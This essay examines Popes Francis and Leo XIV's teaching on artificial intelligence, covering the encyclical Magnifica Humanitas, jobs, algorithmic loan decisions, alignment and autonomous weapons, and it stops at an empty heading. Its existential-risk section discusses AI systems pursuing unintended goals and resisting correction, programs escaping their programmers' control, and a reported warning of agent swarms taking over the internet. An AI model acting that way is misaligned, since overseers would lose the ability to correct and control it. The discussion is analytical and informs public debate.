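# Popes Francis and Leo XIV on artificial intelligence and humanity's future

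## The two popes, their main statements on AI, and Leo XIV's choice of name

Pope Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025, and his successor, Leo XIV, have made artificial intelligence (AI) a subject of Catholic moral teaching and Vatican diplomacy. Francis, an Argentine, devoted a peace message to AI in 2023 and a speech to heads of government in 2024. Leo, a Chicagoan who spent years as a missionary in Peru, cited AI when he explained his choice of papal name two days after his election. A year later he made it the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). An encyclical is a formal teaching letter, among the most authoritative documents a pope issues.

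Both popes praise what AI can do for medicine and science, but worry about who controls it and whom it harms. They also insist that people, not machines, must make certain decisions, above all in war.

### What a pope can do about AI

A pope's authority over AI is the authority to teach. The Church expects the world's roughly 1.4 billion Catholics to take his teaching seriously when they decide for themselves about business, politics or war, but he cannot make a Catholic engineer or minister act on it. He makes civil law only in Vatican City, which covers less than half a square kilometre, so he cannot license AI models, fine companies or outlaw weapons elsewhere.

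The pope heads the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's states and can join treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which it is a party. The Holy See is an observer at the United Nations, so it may speak but not vote. In July 2025, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its observer in Geneva, read out a message on Leo's behalf at a UN summit on AI, Vatican City State reported.

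In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) told the audience at the launch that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to push the experts aside. He said it instead brings an understanding of the human person.

### How papal documents rank

Catholics owe more deference to some kinds of papal statements than to others. Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight* describes an encyclical as a letter to all the bishops, who pass it on to the faithful. An encyclical is part of the pope's ordinary teaching authority, so it carries doctrinal weight but is not a law. An address is a speech to a particular audience, and a message is its written counterpart, usually for an event or an anniversary.

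The guides to this hierarchy differ on where to place the *motu proprio*, a document that a pope issues on his own initiative. EWTN, an American Catholic broadcaster, ranks it first, while InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) ranks it fifth. This difference matters little for the popes' statements on AI, because EWTN ranks encyclicals well above addresses and InfoVaticana ranks them well above messages.

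Officials write a Vatican department's notes, and the pope approves them. His approval gives a note more authority than the department's own opinion, but he is not teaching in his own name, as he does in an encyclical.

Minor texts can still add up. EWTN quotes the rule of the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965: one sign of what a pope really means to teach is how often he repeats it. On AI the two popes have repeated themselves a good deal. The main texts are these:

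- **28 February 2020:** the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed with Microsoft, IBM and others.
- **8 December 2023:** the date on which Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, signed his message for the World Day of Peace, which the Church keeps every 1 January.
- **14 June 2024:** Francis's address to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, at its summit in Italy.
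- **28 January 2025:** *Antiqua et Nova* ("old and new"), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture on artificial and human intelligence.
- **15 May 2026:** the date on which Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed the encyclical. The Vatican published it ten days later.

Before the encyclical, the popes had addressed AI only in texts that rank below an encyclical. A Catholic could take a peace message as advice for the occasion, but an encyclical is harder to set aside.

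### Leo XIV's name

A pope's choice of name often shows whom he means to follow. The cardinals elected Robert Prevost on 8 May 2025, and he took the name Leo XIV. On 10 May, in *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV (2025) told them that he had several reasons for the choice. The main one was Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("of new things") had addressed "the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution". The "social question" was the nineteenth-century term for the misery of industrial workers and the class conflict that came with it.

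Leo XIV said that the Church now offers its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI, which pose "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour".

Leo mentions AI only in that one sentence, near the end of the address, and he names no particular harm or remedy. The speech is mostly about grief for Francis, the cardinals' support and the legacy of the Second Vatican Council. The parallel was still deliberate, and Leo continued it by signing *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

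In the older document, written in 1891, Leo XIII described a few very rich owners and a mass of workers with almost nothing. He rejected socialism and defended private property. But he also held that a wage must be enough for a frugal worker to live on, even if the worker has agreed to less, that workers may form their own associations, and that the state has a duty to protect them. That text is the starting point of Catholic Social Doctrine, the Church's body of teaching on society, the economy and politics.

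### What Leo said about AI in 2025

In the year between the speech to the cardinals and the encyclical, Leo's statements on AI were mostly short messages to people who build or govern it.

He wrote the first on 17 June, to a conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. Executives from leading AI companies attended, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB). In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and asked the executives to judge its benefits and risks by how it affects the whole person, including mind and spirit. He was most specific about the young. He wrote that no generation has had such quick access to information, but that having data is not the same as being intelligent, and young people still need to learn judgement from their elders.

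The second went to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which the UN's telecommunications agency organises. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State and the Holy See's most senior official after the pope, signed it for Leo on 10 July. In *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State*, Parolin (2025) placed responsibility first on those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and then on users. He encouraged the delegates to set up "coordinated local and global governance of AI" and reminded them that some 2.6 billion people still lack access to communication technologies.

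In November Leo addressed the Builders AI Forum at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, whose members develop AI products for the Church's own work. In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Builders AI Forum*, Leo XIV (2025) wrote that invention can be a way of taking part in God's creation and therefore has moral weight: "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity".

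In June, Leo said that much of a tool's moral character comes from its user's intentions. By November, his emphasis had shifted to the designer. Francis had already written in 2023 that the effect of an AI system depends partly on the aims of its owners and developers. The shift matters for the subject of work because a worker who loses a job to a machine has usually had no say in its design or use.

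### The comparison with 1891, tested on work

Labour was one of the three concerns Leo XIV named to the cardinals, and it is the natural place to check whether the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* is a good guide to AI.

Francis had given AI's effect on work a single paragraph, in section 5 of the peace message. Earlier in the message he had granted that AI promises "liberation from drudgery". In section 5 he wrote that industrial uses of AI were rapidly taking over jobs that only people used to do, and he saw a serious danger that a few would gain far more than their share "at the price of the impoverishment of many". He asked the international community to give high priority to the dignity of labourers, employment, job security and just wages.

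Leo XIV goes further into what work is for. Chapter four of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses the value of work before the problem of unemployment. A speech he gave to workers, employers, trade unionists and academics in Buenos Aires on 9 November 2026 helps explain this order. *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina* (Leo XIV, 2026) quotes John Paul II's encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981) on how people share in God's creation through their work. Citing paragraph 150 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo said this remains true even if the very structure of work changes. He also holds that work should develop the person who does it, and that an economy that values workers only for their efficiency gets this the wrong way round.

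Lejtman (2026), in *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA*, reported from the same meeting that Leo XIV said access to work for all must remain a priority of public policy. Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Unregulated AI Threatening Jobs and Workers' Dignity* (2026) adds that Leo wants governments to judge how well an economic model serves people partly by their chances of finding work. He also wrote on X during the visit that "an algorithm cannot replace human discernment or a worker's value".

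If work has this kind of value, an income would not fully compensate people who lose their jobs to machines. This view conflicts with that of people who expect to automate first and redistribute afterwards. But John Paul II counted any human activity as work, paid or unpaid, so his claim about sharing in creation supports raising a child or tending a garden as much as holding a job. To argue for employment as a policy goal, Leo also needs Francis's plainer point that individuals, families and societies depend on employment for their economic well-being.

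The comparison with 1891 fits the division of gains well. Francis's contrast between the few and the many is close to Leo XIII's between owners and the labouring poor. Schneider (2026), in *AI Is the New Gilded Age. Pope Leo Has a Plan*, makes a similar comparison with the United States in the decades after the Civil War, when great industrial fortunes were made. The comparison with 1891 also fits working conditions. Mill workers in the 1880s had to keep up with machines, and Leo XIV writes in the encyclical that AI frequently makes workers adapt to the speed and demands of machines.

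It holds less well for the remedies. In 1891, Leo XIII could defend workers' associations and demand a living wage with some hope of success, because factory owners had nothing to sell without workers. If software does the job, the owner has no need to bargain, and a just wage doesn't help someone nobody wants to hire. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a Catholic Stand essay on the encyclical, criticises chapter four on related grounds, arguing that Leo XIV responds to AI by retreating to the dignity of the worker, unemployment and fair pay, which are "the categories of 1891 and 1981".

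The damage depends on how much human work AI replaces. Nineteenth-century machines also destroyed whole trades, such as handloom weaving, but other jobs appeared. AI breaks that pattern only if it can also do the new jobs, which is the goal of any company trying to build a machine that can do everything a person can.

Another difference from 1891 is who holds power. A parliament then could send inspectors into the mills on its own territory. In paragraph 5 of the encyclical, Leo XIV observes that private, transnational firms now drive the development of the technology. A government can still police how employers within its borders use AI, but the company that trained the model may answer to another government. Leo XIII's appeal to the state to protect its workers addresses only part of that problem.

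Leo XIII described the effects of factories on people after they had been running for about a century, while Leo XIV signed his encyclical three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Francis's paragraph on vanishing jobs contains no figures. The warnings about work from Francis and Leo XIV are therefore partly forecasts. Leo XIV was careful at the launch, describing a transformation of similar magnitude to that of 1891, "with perhaps even greater consequences".

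The economist and 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2026) welcomes the encyclical in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, but he thinks Leo left out the most important question by never challenging the industry's basic aim of imitating human abilities and automating human tasks. Acemoglu would rather have AI that helps an electrician diagnose a fault or a nurse interpret symptoms. One of his reasons is that people and machines are good at different things, so a machine that complements people is more productive than one that copies them. This argument weakens as machines get better at what people do.

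His other argument is that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and reduced middle-skill work, so the promise that redistribution will follow has a poor record. He expects the damage to be worse in poor countries, where a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty.

Leo XIV told AI builders in Rome that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. That premise already covered the choice to build a substitute for the nurse instead of an aid. He had no model for this argument in *Rerum Novarum*, because Leo XIII took the machines as given and argued about the terms on which people worked them.

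## What the popes say AI is, and how it could harm humanity

Francis and Leo's worry about lost jobs is part of a wider argument about AI, which begins with what they think these systems are.

### Imitation and understanding

Francis wrote in his peace message that science has no single definition of artificial intelligence. He used the term for various techniques that aim to make machines imitate human mental abilities. He liked the plural "forms of intelligence" because it emphasizes what he called the "unbridgeable" gap between such machines and the human person. He described these forms of intelligence as "fragmentary" because they can imitate or reproduce only certain functions of human intelligence.

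Some of Francis's evidence was practical. Language models "hallucinate", or produce plausible but baseless statements. Forecasting algorithms offer "only statistical approximations", and Francis thought that part of reality could never be calculated, however much computing power people used. Errors are weak evidence of a permanent gap, though, because engineers can reduce them.

In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that AI systems have no body, experience or conscience, and that they do not understand what they produce. A chatbot could lack all of these even if it never made a mistake, so better engineering would not affect his claim.

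This claim is hard to reconcile with the paragraph before it. In paragraph 98, Leo writes that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built, and that their internal workings remain unknown. That is a fair description of a language model. Instead of writing rules for it to follow, its developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and run a procedure that changes them little by little until the network's output improves. Researchers can explain only some of what the numbers do. If nobody knows what goes on inside, it is unclear how Leo can be certain that there is no understanding or experience there.

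The best reply is that Leo never relied on looking inside a network. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note Francis approved, starts from the Christian belief that intelligence is an essential part of how God made humans in his own image. CAPP-USA's *Antiqua et Nova*, a commentary on the note, quotes a passage that credits human intelligence with "grasping the meaning of what has been understood" and with contemplating existence beyond what can be measured. On this view, understanding is something a whole living person does. No discovery about a network's internal numbers would make it a person, so Leo can admit he doesn't understand those numbers and still be sure of his conclusion.

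Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, pointed out that news coverage of the note concentrated on regulation, while much of the text is about what a human being is. The popes' confidence about machines comes from their answer to that question, so a reader who answers it differently has little reason to share that confidence.

The popes' view of the person may not be enough to support Leo's claim in paragraph 99 that machines have no experience. Catholic thinkers have long held that animals feel pain and pleasure although they lack a rational soul, so on their view a being can have experience without being a person. Leo needs a further premise, perhaps that only living things can feel. Philosophers are divided on that premise, and it doesn't follow from the belief that God made humans in his image.

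OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the models had no proof to copy. If "fragmentary" means that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out, the proof refutes it. The proof also counts against paragraph 99 if "understanding" means the ability to use ideas correctly on a new problem.

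A system that feels nothing can produce a correct proof, so we can't tell from this proof whether the system that produced it has experiences or a conscience. Lean checked the same proof, and hardly anyone thinks Lean has an inner life.

The popes may be right that machines lack a human kind of understanding, but this doesn't mean machines will remain weak. Most of the harms the popes describe depend on what AI can do and who controls it, so the arguments about those harms don't require paragraph 99 to be right.

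### Design choices and the technocratic paradigm

Leo argues in paragraph 104 that technology is never neutral, because its design embodies choices. He rejects the view, which many engineers would share, that only its users can make it good or bad. Francis had said that research in general is not neutral either, because its direction reflects the values of its time. He wanted people to regard AI devices as "socio-technical systems", because their impact also depends on the situations in which people use them.

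By itself, the claim is close to a truism, since everything people make has a purpose. It becomes interesting when someone can identify a specific choice and who gains from it. For instance, the designers of a video feed can tune it to keep viewers watching or to leave them satisfied after ten minutes, and advertisers pay for the longer viewing.

Francis thought such choices so often go the same way because of what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of deciding personal, social and economic questions on the basis of efficiency, control and profit. In the peace message he described an alliance of the economy with technology that favours efficiency and tends to ignore "anything unrelated to its immediate interests". No one has to be wicked for this to happen, since a manager who asks only whether a tool is faster and cheaper will never learn what else it does.

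### How a loan decision can go wrong

Francis said AI systems might come to decide whether a mortgage applicant is a safe risk, whether someone suits a job, whether a convict will reoffend, and who should receive asylum or social assistance. The mortgage example illustrates most of his worries.

Francis wrote that algorithms risk "replicating the injustices and prejudices of the environments where they originate". Suppose a bus driver from a poor district applies for a loan at a bank that uses a scoring system bought from a software company. The company chose to train the system to predict which borrowers will repay on time, though the bank could have asked for one that predicts which loans would do borrowers the most good at a tolerable loss. The system learned from past loans. Banks used to refuse most people in the driver's district, so the system has few records of anyone there repaying,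 and it gives the driver a low score.

The driver also missed payments ten years ago, after a divorce. A branch manager might have asked why and accepted the explanation. The system counts the missed payments but cannot take the reason into account. Francis insisted that algorithms must not eliminate "the possibility of an individual changing and leaving his or her past behind".

In the past, a prejudiced manager could do only limited damage, because the driver could apply to another bank. But if six banks have bought the same system, all six refuse. Francis blamed the loss of "different levels of mediation", the people who each reviewed a case and could correct one another. Without them, he thought, errors multiply and add up to social inequality. As fewer people in the driver's district buy homes, the local economy suffers, and the next round of data makes the district look even riskier.

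When the driver complains, the loan officer blames the score and the bank blames the software company, which says that it only supplied a tool and that the bank set the threshold. Each is partly right. Leo argues in paragraphs 102 to 105 that automated judgments about people hide who is responsible for them. Francis had written that producers might evade their duty to the community in this way.

An asylum seeker would be worse off than the driver, because no other government office can hear the claim. The decision also legally depends on whether this particular person has good reason to fear persecution, and a score can only reflect how similar applicants fared.

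Defenders of automation have a good answer to part of this. Human officials are also prejudiced and inconsistent, and they can hide their reasons, even from themselves. An auditor can run the driver's application through the software a thousand times with different postcodes, which nobody can do with a branch manager. Software can make discrimination easier to find if the bank lets an auditor in and the law holds someone responsible for the result. Institutions can fix the hidden responsibility Francis complains about, but his complaint about forgiveness is harder to answer, because a lender that ignores the past has little else to judge an applicant by.

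### Who owns the systems, and whose morality they follow

In paragraphs 95, 108 and 109, Leo describes data and computing power becoming concentrated in a few hands. This is the same pattern as the bus driver's six banks depending on one supplier, but on a far larger scale. Francis had feared that knowledge and wealth would build up in this way and put democratic societies at grave risk.

The economics of AI support the popes' view that a few companies control the technology. Training a leading model takes so many chips that few companies can afford it. A successful model then attracts customers, whose payments and data help the company train the next one. Some developers let anyone download their models, which spreads the use of AI much more widely than the popes suggest but does less to spread the ability to build a new model from scratch.

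Francis was also concerned about influence that people don't notice. He wrote that companies and political actors can extract data from the traces people leave online and use it to control "mental and relational habits", often without people's knowledge. This can be harder to detect than a monopolist's overcharging, because people whose feeds have slowly changed what they want may see nothing to complain about.

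This concern with ownership explains Leo's criticism of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions, which many AI safety researchers consider the central problem. In paragraph 107 Leo writes that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality.

He is separating two questions that are often both called "alignment". The first is technical and asks whether a system will reliably follow the values its developers tried to give it. Who chose those values, and who can change them, is a political question. Progress on the technical question can make the political one more urgent, because a perfectly aligned system would apply its owners' preferences in every conversation, including with people who have never heard of those owners. Some companies publish the principles they train their models on, so outsiders can object to those principles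 but can't vote on them.

Leo's objection must be to power without accountability. He cannot mean that a vote would make the values right, because the Church does not decide moral truth by majority, and a small number of bishops define its teaching. The objection is reasonable, but a version of it applies to the popes too. The obvious defence is that a Catholic can stop following the Church's teaching, whereas the bus driver cannot opt out of the score.

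Leo still sees value in the technical work of instilling sound judgment in AI (paragraph 198). He needs to, because how democratically a country chooses values for AI makes no difference if developers cannot make a system follow any values reliably. Paragraph 107 is best read as a claim that alignment is insufficient, and it gives no reason to think alignment is unnecessary.

### Artificial companions and human limits

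Leo also worries about what AI may do to people's desires. In paragraph 100 he argues that simulated companionship weakens the wish for real relationships. This might happen because a companion app is available at any hour, is never in a bad mood and needs nothing in return. After a year of using one, a person may be less keen to see a friend who is late and wants to talk about his own troubles.

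Whether an app displaces human relationships is a factual question, and the answer may differ from person to person. A widower who sees nobody has no relationships to displace, and practicing conversation could even make him more willing to look for company. A teenager who hasn't yet learned to make up after a quarrel has more to lose. Researchers could test Leo's claim by following people like these over several years. The claim doesn't depend on whether machines feel anything, since a person can neglect friends for a machine either way.

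The other worry is transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and, some hope, death. Leo objects in paragraphs 115 to 120 that transhumanists treat human limits as defects. Francis had already complained in his message that an efficiency-minded culture overlooks the "sense of limit". He wrote that human beings are mortal by definition, and that if we try to overcome every limit through technology, we "risk losing control over ourselves". He thought the pursuit of absolute freedom could end in a "technological dictatorship". He also gave a religious reason for accepting limits, which is that people can receive fulfilment as a gift only if they accept that they are creatures.

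But in the same message Francis gave thanks for the science that has remedied "countless ills". Smallpox was once a limit on human life too. If it is good to cure cancer in a fifty-year-old, it is hard to see why it would be presumptuous to slow the ageing that leads to cancer at eighty. The popes need a way to distinguish healing people from remaking them, and calling something a limit does not provide one.

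The popes' case is stronger as a warning about how people would treat one another. If people come to see dependence as a design fault, they may lose patience with those who remain dependent, such as someone with dementia or a severely disabled child. The rich would presumably buy the improvements first, which fits Francis's fear that inequalities could "grow out of proportion".

### Statements on existential risk

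Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Francis came close to discussing this at the start of the peace message, where he wrote about technology in general. He said that scientific and technical advances give people new options, "including some that may pose a risk to our survival". His footnote cites paragraph 104 of *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, which recalls the atomic bombs of 1945. When he turned to AI a few lines later, he wrote of "grave risks" to justice and harmony among peoples but did not repeat the word "survival".

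*Antiqua et Nova* says autonomous weapons pose an "existential risk", a danger that "demands serious attention", in a passage quoted by Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025). The concern is that weapons acting without human intervention could kill on a vast scale. It does not extend to a civilian system that escapes its developers' control.

In paragraph 14 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo warned against "unfounded fears". On 28 September 2026, four months after the encyclical came out, he made clear that he did not count experts' fears of catastrophe among them. According to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report, a journalist on his flight home from France asked what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. "We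 can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," Leo answered. He said that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the specialists' concerns seriously and that he did not think they were "fake news".

According to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), Leo said the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study so that AI would not reach a point "where it could destroy humanity". He also mentioned the danger that AI might "remove humanity from the conversation". He said he was "relatively optimistic" that people could prevent this.

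Leo's remarks to reporters on the plane go further than anything in Francis's message or the 2025 note, because he spoke of AI itself as the possible cause of humanity's destruction. He gave no probability and did not describe how it might happen, and such remarks carry far less authority than an encyclical. Still, he treated the danger as real when he could easily have changed the subject.

Francis assumed in 2023 that human beings would go on determining the purpose of what machines do. People who worry about rogue AI doubt that. They fear that a capable system might pursue a goal its developers never intended and resist correction. Leo's own encyclical supports part of their reasoning. If developers cultivate systems whose inner workings they do not know, as he writes in paragraph 98, they cannot look inside a system to check what goal it is pursuing. Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI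 lacks experience and a conscience, but a system would need neither to do great damage, and the lack of a conscience might make things worse.

Leo's two great fears, catastrophe and concentrated power, can also lead to conflicting policies. Someone afraid of a rogue system may want only a few closely watched laboratories to build the strongest models, but that could create the monopoly Leo also fears. He would have to show how a small number of developers could be both safe and accountable to everyone else.

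President Donald Trump holds nearly the opposite view of the danger. ABC News reported that he had called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. He has often warned that the United States must stay ahead of China. Leo did not name Trump in the quoted remarks, referring only to what "some have said". He also mentioned financial or other benefit, but his wording leaves it unclear whether he meant the motives of those who give the warnings or of those who dismiss them.

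Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. It is fair to question his motives, because he sells AI and a frightening product can sound impressive, though a self-interested warning can still be correct. Anthropic and several other large AI companies have also called for slower development, which would be odd if they only wanted to sell more AI, unless they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

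Trump's argument that China might take the lead if the United States slowed down alone is more serious than the word "hoax". But it describes a drawback of acting on the risk and is no evidence that the risk is imaginary. A week before Leo spoke, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, where Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control". Trump dismissed calls for regulation, but the two agreed to explore a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This suggests that both governments expect some things to go wrong, even as they compete.

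## Decisions that must stay human, and the call to ban autonomous weapons

Human control was also the main demand of Francis's speech to heads of government on 14 June 2024. According to Reuters' *Pope Francis tells G7 that humans must not lose control of AI* (2024), he was the first pope to address a G7 summit. Italy, the host, had invited him to a special session on AI, as Nordot reported. Because time was limited, he read out only part of his five-page speech, but the full text went into the official record, according to Sunday Examiner's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The Holy See Press Office (2024) also released the full text.

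### The G7 address

In *An exciting and fearsome tool*, Francis (2024) hoped that AI would widen access to knowledge and speed up research, and repeated his fear that it would increase inequality. He compared AI with a flint knife, which early humans used both to cut hides and to kill each other. The person holding a knife controls it, he said, but AI can adapt to its task and, if people design it that way, make choices independently of its user.

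The speech depends on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistics. People can also decide, which for Francis takes "a practical evaluation" and the good judgment that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. A satnav, for example, can choose the fastest route to a hospital, but the driver decides that visiting a sick uncle matters more than getting to work on time. Francis concluded that people must always keep such decisions for themselves, and that they would have no hope if they had to "depend on the choices of machines".

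This describes a satnav more accurately than the AI agents of 2026, which split a large task into steps, compare ways of doing it and change their plans when something fails. It holds up better as a point about responsibility. A court can ask a person to explain a decision and can punish them for it, and the person may come to regret it. Leo XIV relied on the same idea on 30 October 2026, when he told a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life that he opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because the people they harmed would then have nobody to confront (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026).

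Francis's main example was a judge who may not really use the power to decide. Some judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home with the help of software that predicts whether the prisoner will commit the same crime again. The software uses the offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and Francis said that it may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Even an old parking fine could count against the prisoner. He feared that in practice the machine would have "the last word", although a judge signs the order. A judge with forty cases that day has good reason to follow the software's prediction, and will face less criticism in the press for having followed it if the prisoner reoffends.

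Francis told the leaders that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" but repeats what it finds, a claim that the local smoothing proof has since refuted. He was more far-sighted about control. He expected AI programs to communicate directly with each other to improve their performance, and he warned that neither users nor the original programmers would fully control the advanced ones. If he was right, asking people to stay in charge is not enough, because somebody has to build systems that let them. Francis said politicians were responsible for creating the right conditions.

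### From human oversight to a ban

A lethal autonomous weapon is designed to select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Francis told the G7 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

In section 6 of the peace message, signed in December 2023, Francis asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems, which an army could claim to provide while still buying autonomous weapons. Six months later, at the G7, he went further and asked governments to reconsider developing and using such weapons "and ultimately ban their use", starting with greater human control.

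The Holy See has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva for more than a decade, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). In 2024, Francis became the first pope to make the request in person to leaders who could order such weapons or refuse to.

In December 2025, during his first year as pope, Leo complained that political and military leaders were increasingly escaping responsibility by leaving decisions about life and death to machines (Payne, *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, 2026). The Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium on AI weapons development in February 2026 (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026). By contrast, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the armed forces the month before to "more fully incorporate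 AI and Autonomy into military planning".

On 14 May, the day before he signed the encyclical, Leo gave a speech at La Sapienza University in Rome. He said that events in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran illustrated "the inhuman evolution of the relationship between war and new technologies", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech*. At the launch of the encyclical, he warned of weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", as quoted in JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*.

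In paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo rules out entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI. This is a moral prohibition, and in those paragraphs he calls for a shared international framework rather than a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) describes the encyclical as a call for regulation. Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training who does humanitarian work, would go further and take Leo's word "disarm" literally for weapons, with a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits other autonomous weapons.

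In his October speech, Leo himself encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (English version from Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He cited the encyclical for the principle of human control, but not for the ban.

### The encyclical's criteria, applied to a targeting system

Leo sets three criteria for AI in war: an identifiable person must be responsible, people must have time to judge, and armed forces must protect civilians. He also requires that investigators be able to trace decisions, that human control be effective, and that states agree on a shared framework.

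Suppose an army has software that analyzes drone video and phone records and recommends 120 targets an hour. A single officer approves or rejects them all, which leaves 30 seconds for each. The software is right 95% of the time.

The army can easily name someone responsible, because the officer's login is on every approval. But the commander who gave one person 120 targets an hour made the more important decision, so the criterion of responsibility is of little use unless it also applies to the commander.

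Thirty seconds is too little time for judgment. The officer can read a summary and look at a picture, but cannot ask anyone who knows the street. Six of the 120 recommendations are wrong, and because the officer cannot tell which six, the civilians in those places have only the software's accuracy to protect them.

A log would record what the software recommended and when the officer approved it, but not why the software picked a particular house if nobody can explain the model's output. To check whether the control is effective, an inspector could count how often the officer refuses, since an officer who approves all 120 targets, hour after hour, isn't controlling anything.

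The army could fix much of this by limiting the number of recommendations to what its staff can check. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one officer can review six targets an hour, and the army would need twenty officers to keep up the original pace. It may well refuse to set a limit, because it bought the software for speed and the enemy may not have one. The need for both sides to accept the limit is a practical reason for Leo's shared framework.

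The encyclical's criteria would rule out this system, but a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not, because a person approves every attack. In this case, Leo's criteria are stricter than a treaty ban, which he did not ask for in those paragraphs.

### Whether machines could spare more civilians

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or anger, which do not affect machines. A machine also does not need to shoot first to protect itself. If machines could tell combatants from civilians more consistently than soldiers do, more civilians would die if a human had to make the decision.

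Leo replies in paragraph 198 that moral judgment is not calculation. The Holy See expanded on this in a working paper for the Geneva conference in November. Payne reported that the diplomats described moral judgment as involving conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as persons. According to InfoVaticana, the diplomats also think only human virtues equip anyone to apply two rules of the law of war. Distinction requires an attacker to separate combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage.

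Leo's reply does not answer the argument about outcomes. Suppose soldiers attacking a town would kill ten civilians and machines would kill three. Using the machines would save seven lives, even if they only calculate. Distinction also depends partly on telling a rifle from a spade, which software may do well. Leo's reply works better for proportionality, because there is no common unit for weighing the military value of destroying a bridge against the lives of the family beside it.

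Francis gave a more direct answer at the G7, in a passage about ethics in general. He said that results alone do not settle an ethical decision, which must also respect "the values at stake" and the duties that follow from them. On that view, it can be wrong to let a machine kill even if it would kill fewer people, much as most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Anyone who takes this position has to accept that it may sometimes lead to more deaths. They also need to explain what is special about AI, since a gun crew firing at a map reference doesn't recognise its victims as persons either.

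The popes' side also has arguments about outcomes. The Holy See warned in the working paper that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The diplomats also argued that AI separates the people who make decisions from the human cost of war. If that makes leaders readier to fight, machines that kill a third as many civilians per attack could still kill more in total. A software fault could also make a thousand drones err at once, which is unlikely to happen with a thousand soldiers. These are forecasts, as is the claim that machines would be more careful.

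An army could also get some of the accuracy without handing over the decision, by using software that blocks a shot when it detects a child while only a person can authorise one. Francis objected to machines choosing to kill, and this software could only prevent a shot. The arrangement fails when the enemy jams the radio link to a drone, which must then either give up the attack or continue without human control. Armies want autonomy partly for that situation, in which following the popes' rule would put them at a real military disadvantage.

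### The passage on "just war"

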